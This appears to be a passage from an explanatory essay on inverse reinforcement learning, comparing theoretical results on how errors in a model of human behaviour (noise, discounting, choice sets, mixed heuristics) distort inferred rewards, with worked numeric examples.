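In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to infer the person's taste $\rho$. It is near 1 if they prefer high numbers and near 0 if they prefer low ones. The observer sees one choice, very close to 1, and infers that $\rho$ is near 1. But if $\rho$ is almost 0, this person has a bias that makes them overrate a tiny band of numbers around the one they picked, by a factor of a billion. If the band is a trillionth wide, they still pick a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the noisily rational model describes them almost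 perfectly. Yet an observer who knew about the bias would infer that $\rho$ is near 0.

Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a bias for any task with continuous actions and any set of observations. They consider this bias unlikely in practice because it has to occur at exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

They also prove a more hopeful result. They measure model error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written $D_{KL}$, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's real probability and its probability in the model. It is 0 for a perfect model. If $\hat\rho$ is the inferred reward parameter, then under two assumptions

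$$E\,\|\hat\rho - \rho\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\big[\,D_{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model})\,\big]$$

The first assumption is that only one reward function fits the data best. The second is *strong log-concavity*, which means that moving the reward parameter away from its best-fitting value worsens the fit by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance.

With plenty of data, the inferred reward is the one that best fits the person's behavior under the observer's model. The true reward can fit worse by at most the model error, because no model can predict the person better than the person's real probabilities do. So if the model error is small, the true reward fits nearly as well as the inferred one and must be close to it.

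The bound is linear in the squared distance, so the observer has to cut the model error to a quarter to halve the largest possible distance. The bound also depends on the constant $c$, which is about 0.045 under noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$ for a choice between two options whose values differ by at most 3. If the model predicts 50% for an action that the person takes 57% of the time, the model error is 0.01. The bound then allows the inferred difference in value to be wrong by up to 0.67, though the actual error is 0.28.

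Strong log-concavity rules out cases where an action becomes less attractive and then more attractive again as a reward rises. This assumption can fail even in simple, natural tasks. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

In their simulations, when people overestimated their control, discounted the future too steeply or were still learning, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer tried to infer the pad's location using a model that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation, and its estimates improved steadily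 as the share of imitation rose.

That is encouraging, but the test was mild. The observer had to infer only one number, and the imitation also stood in for the real players, so the model moved straight towards the truth. Better models of people don't necessarily improve so directly.

An observer also can't measure the model error without already knowing what the person wants. In the example of the snack and the distant meal, the noisily rational model fits the choices perfectly by giving the meal a value of 0.61. Given the meal's real value of 2.45, the same model predicts that the person will pick the snack 39% of the time. The person actually picks it 80% of the time, so the model error is 0.35. A perfect fit to the observed choices is therefore no evidence that the model error is small.

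### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out exactly how a person can deviate from the observer's model without making the observer's conclusions wrong, when data is unlimited. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will correctly infer the best policy if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often. The exact frequencies don't matter. The snack eater doesn't meet this condition, because they take the worse option most often.

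Ranking all policies correctly is much harder than identifying the best one. Suppose tea is worth 3 to someone, coffee 2 and juice 1, but out of habit they choose tea 60% of the time, juice 30% and coffee 10%. An observer who assumes the person is noisily rational correctly infers that tea is best, but will offer juice instead of coffee when the tea runs out. The observer gets the whole ranking right only if the person really is noisily rational, though the assumed noise parameter can be wrong. If the observer instead assumes perfect planning, the inference is reliable only when the person never deviates from it.

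The noise parameter can matter when data is limited. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated people at four noise levels on grids, from random to optimal, and had the observer assume each level in turn. Slightly underestimating people's rationality seemed safer than overestimating it, presumably because an observer who expects few mistakes infers too much from each one.

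A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors on a scale where 0 means two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. They prove that in any task where actions affect what happens next, even the smallest error in the discount factor can produce an error of 0.5 on this scale.

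To see how, suppose someone can do nothing, which is worth 0, or take an action that brings one reward now and another a step later. They take the action 73% of the time, so with $\beta = 1$ it is worth 1 to them. They discount by 0.9 per step, but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer might infer a reward of −181 now and 200 later, because $-181 + 0.91 \times 200 = 1$. With the person's real discount factor, these rewards add up to $-181 + 180 = -1$, so the action looks like a mistake.

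The error is large only because two huge rewards almost cancel. If the observer knew that the later reward was at most 10 in size, the total could be off by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate say that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid their negative results, but the observer would have to be sure that the true one was not among those ruled out.

Errors about what actions lead to can do similar damage. Suppose a step to the right on an icy square is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. An observer who mistakes ice for firm ground, or firm ground for ice, can confuse these two reward functions and reach the opposite conclusion about whether the person likes going right.

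*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a milder kind of error, in which the person acts like a noisily rational person with a slightly different reward function that stays the same in every environment. With enough data, acting on the inferred rewards in new environments then gives results about as good as the person's own. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal or noisier than the observer thinks, but not the snack eater, who acts as if the meal were worth a quarter of its value when far away and its full value when next door.

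### How both results can be true

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will improve the inferred rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in those models can be disastrous. Their theorems concern different things, so they don't contradict each other.

| | Hong and colleagues' upper bound | Skalse and Abate (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | Only one fits best | Many may fit equally well |
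| Error in the inferred reward | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how they rank policies |
| Guarantee | On average over sets of observations | In the worst case |

How much a wrong model matters depends heavily on how the error is measured. Suppose tea is better than coffee by 0.02, so that a noisily rational person with $\beta = 1$ takes it 50.5% of the time. A tiny error in the model could make coffee seem better by 0.02. The squared distance between the true and inferred values is only 0.0016, but the error is the largest possible on Skalse and Abate's scale because the ranking of the drinks is reversed. They use this kind of example to show that, under any model where behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking.

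The squared distance between parameters is a sensible measure only if the observer knows how noisy the person is. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ can't tell a slight preference for tea from a strong one in a very careless person. The squared distance does have the advantage of giving little weight to confusing two drinks that are almost equally good, a mistake that hardly matters.

Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many reward functions fit the data equally well, which violates Hong and colleagues' first assumption, and that nobody knows how often the second holds. Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, Hong and colleagues' formula limits the model error only to 4.4, while predicting every choice by tossing a coin would give an error of at most 0.69.

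But Skalse and Abate's results don't show that large errors are common. In their framework, a single pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail, even if it works for almost all others. They suggest studying how often a model fails when some reward functions are more likely than others. Such a study would be more useful than either theorem for an observer with good prior knowledge of what people want.

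### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in a flashy packet and buys them. An observer who thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper packet concludes that they like flashy packaging and higher prices.

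Freedman and colleagues simulated a machine that was wrong about which options a person had considered. They used four grids containing lava, with 24 cases of each type of error. The error usually made no difference to what the machine did. When the machine's list included everything the person had considered, plus a better option that the person lacked, the average loss was 0.23. When the list also left out some of the person's options, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. In those cases, the person's choice could be the worst on the machine's list. For example, someone who took the least bad of two routes through lava seemed to be seeking out lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a longer list.

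Economists find similar effects. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) found that much less risk aversion could explain real insurance choices if people differed in which options they considered. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) simulated analysts who lump several options together as "other". If the "other" options tend to be poor when tea is on offer and good when coffee is, the analysts overrate tea and underrate coffee.

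### One average planner for several heuristics

These results help show what happens when an observer fits one general planner to a person who uses different heuristics for different tasks. Suppose someone counts distant restaurants at a quarter of their value when choosing where to eat, but counts distant cinemas at full value. They are otherwise noisily rational, with $\beta = 1$. The observer knows that distance affects the person's choices, but assumes that the effect is the same for restaurants and cinemas.

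To measure the effect, the observer first watches equal numbers of choices about food and films, in which the nearby option is worth 2 and the distant one 4. The person takes the nearby option 73% of the time for food and 12% for films, or about 43% overall. The single planner that best fits these choices counts distant options at 0.58 of their value. It predicts 43% in both domains, which matches the overall average exactly but is too low for food and too high for films.

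The observer then uses this planner to infer the value of another restaurant and another cinema. Both are far away, and the nearby alternative is again worth 2.

| | Nearby option taken | Real value of the distant option | Value inferred with the average planner | Value inferred with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 78% | 3 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| Films | 62% | 1.5 | 2.61 | 1.5 |

The average planner gets the person's preferences backwards in both domains. It implies that they prefer the nearby snack and the distant cinema, when they prefer the distant restaurant and the nearby cinema. Ignoring the bias would have given the right answer for cinemas. More observations wouldn't help, because the planner already reproduces the 78% and the 62% exactly with these inferred values.

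The average planner has the right type of bias for food, but the bias is too weak. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that this can still be better than assuming no bias. If the distant restaurant were worth 6, the average planner would infer 2.61 and correctly conclude that the person prefers it, while the model without a bias would infer 1.5. But Chan and colleagues' simulated people always had the same bias. Here the person has a bias when choosing food but not films, so correcting for it in both creates an error in films.

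Hong and colleagues' bound also offers little protection, because the model error is not small. Given the real values, the average planner's predictions are off by about 21 percentage points for food and 13 for films.

The same problem arises within a single domain. Horter and colleagues criticise methods that assume everyone is less rational in a scenario where people tend to be biased, because these methods also give less weight to the answers of people who avoided the bias.

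An observer can detect the problem if they know what the person wants in some tasks of each kind. In the example, they would only need to compare the prediction of 43% with the 73% for food and the 12% for films, instead of checking the overall average. *Supervised Reward Inference*, which calls standard inference highly brittle to a wrong model, proposes using tasks with known rewards to learn directly how behaviour maps to rewards, without fitting a planner first. That avoids choosing between one planner and several, but a system trained only on choices about food would still have no data showing that the person treats distant cinemas differently.
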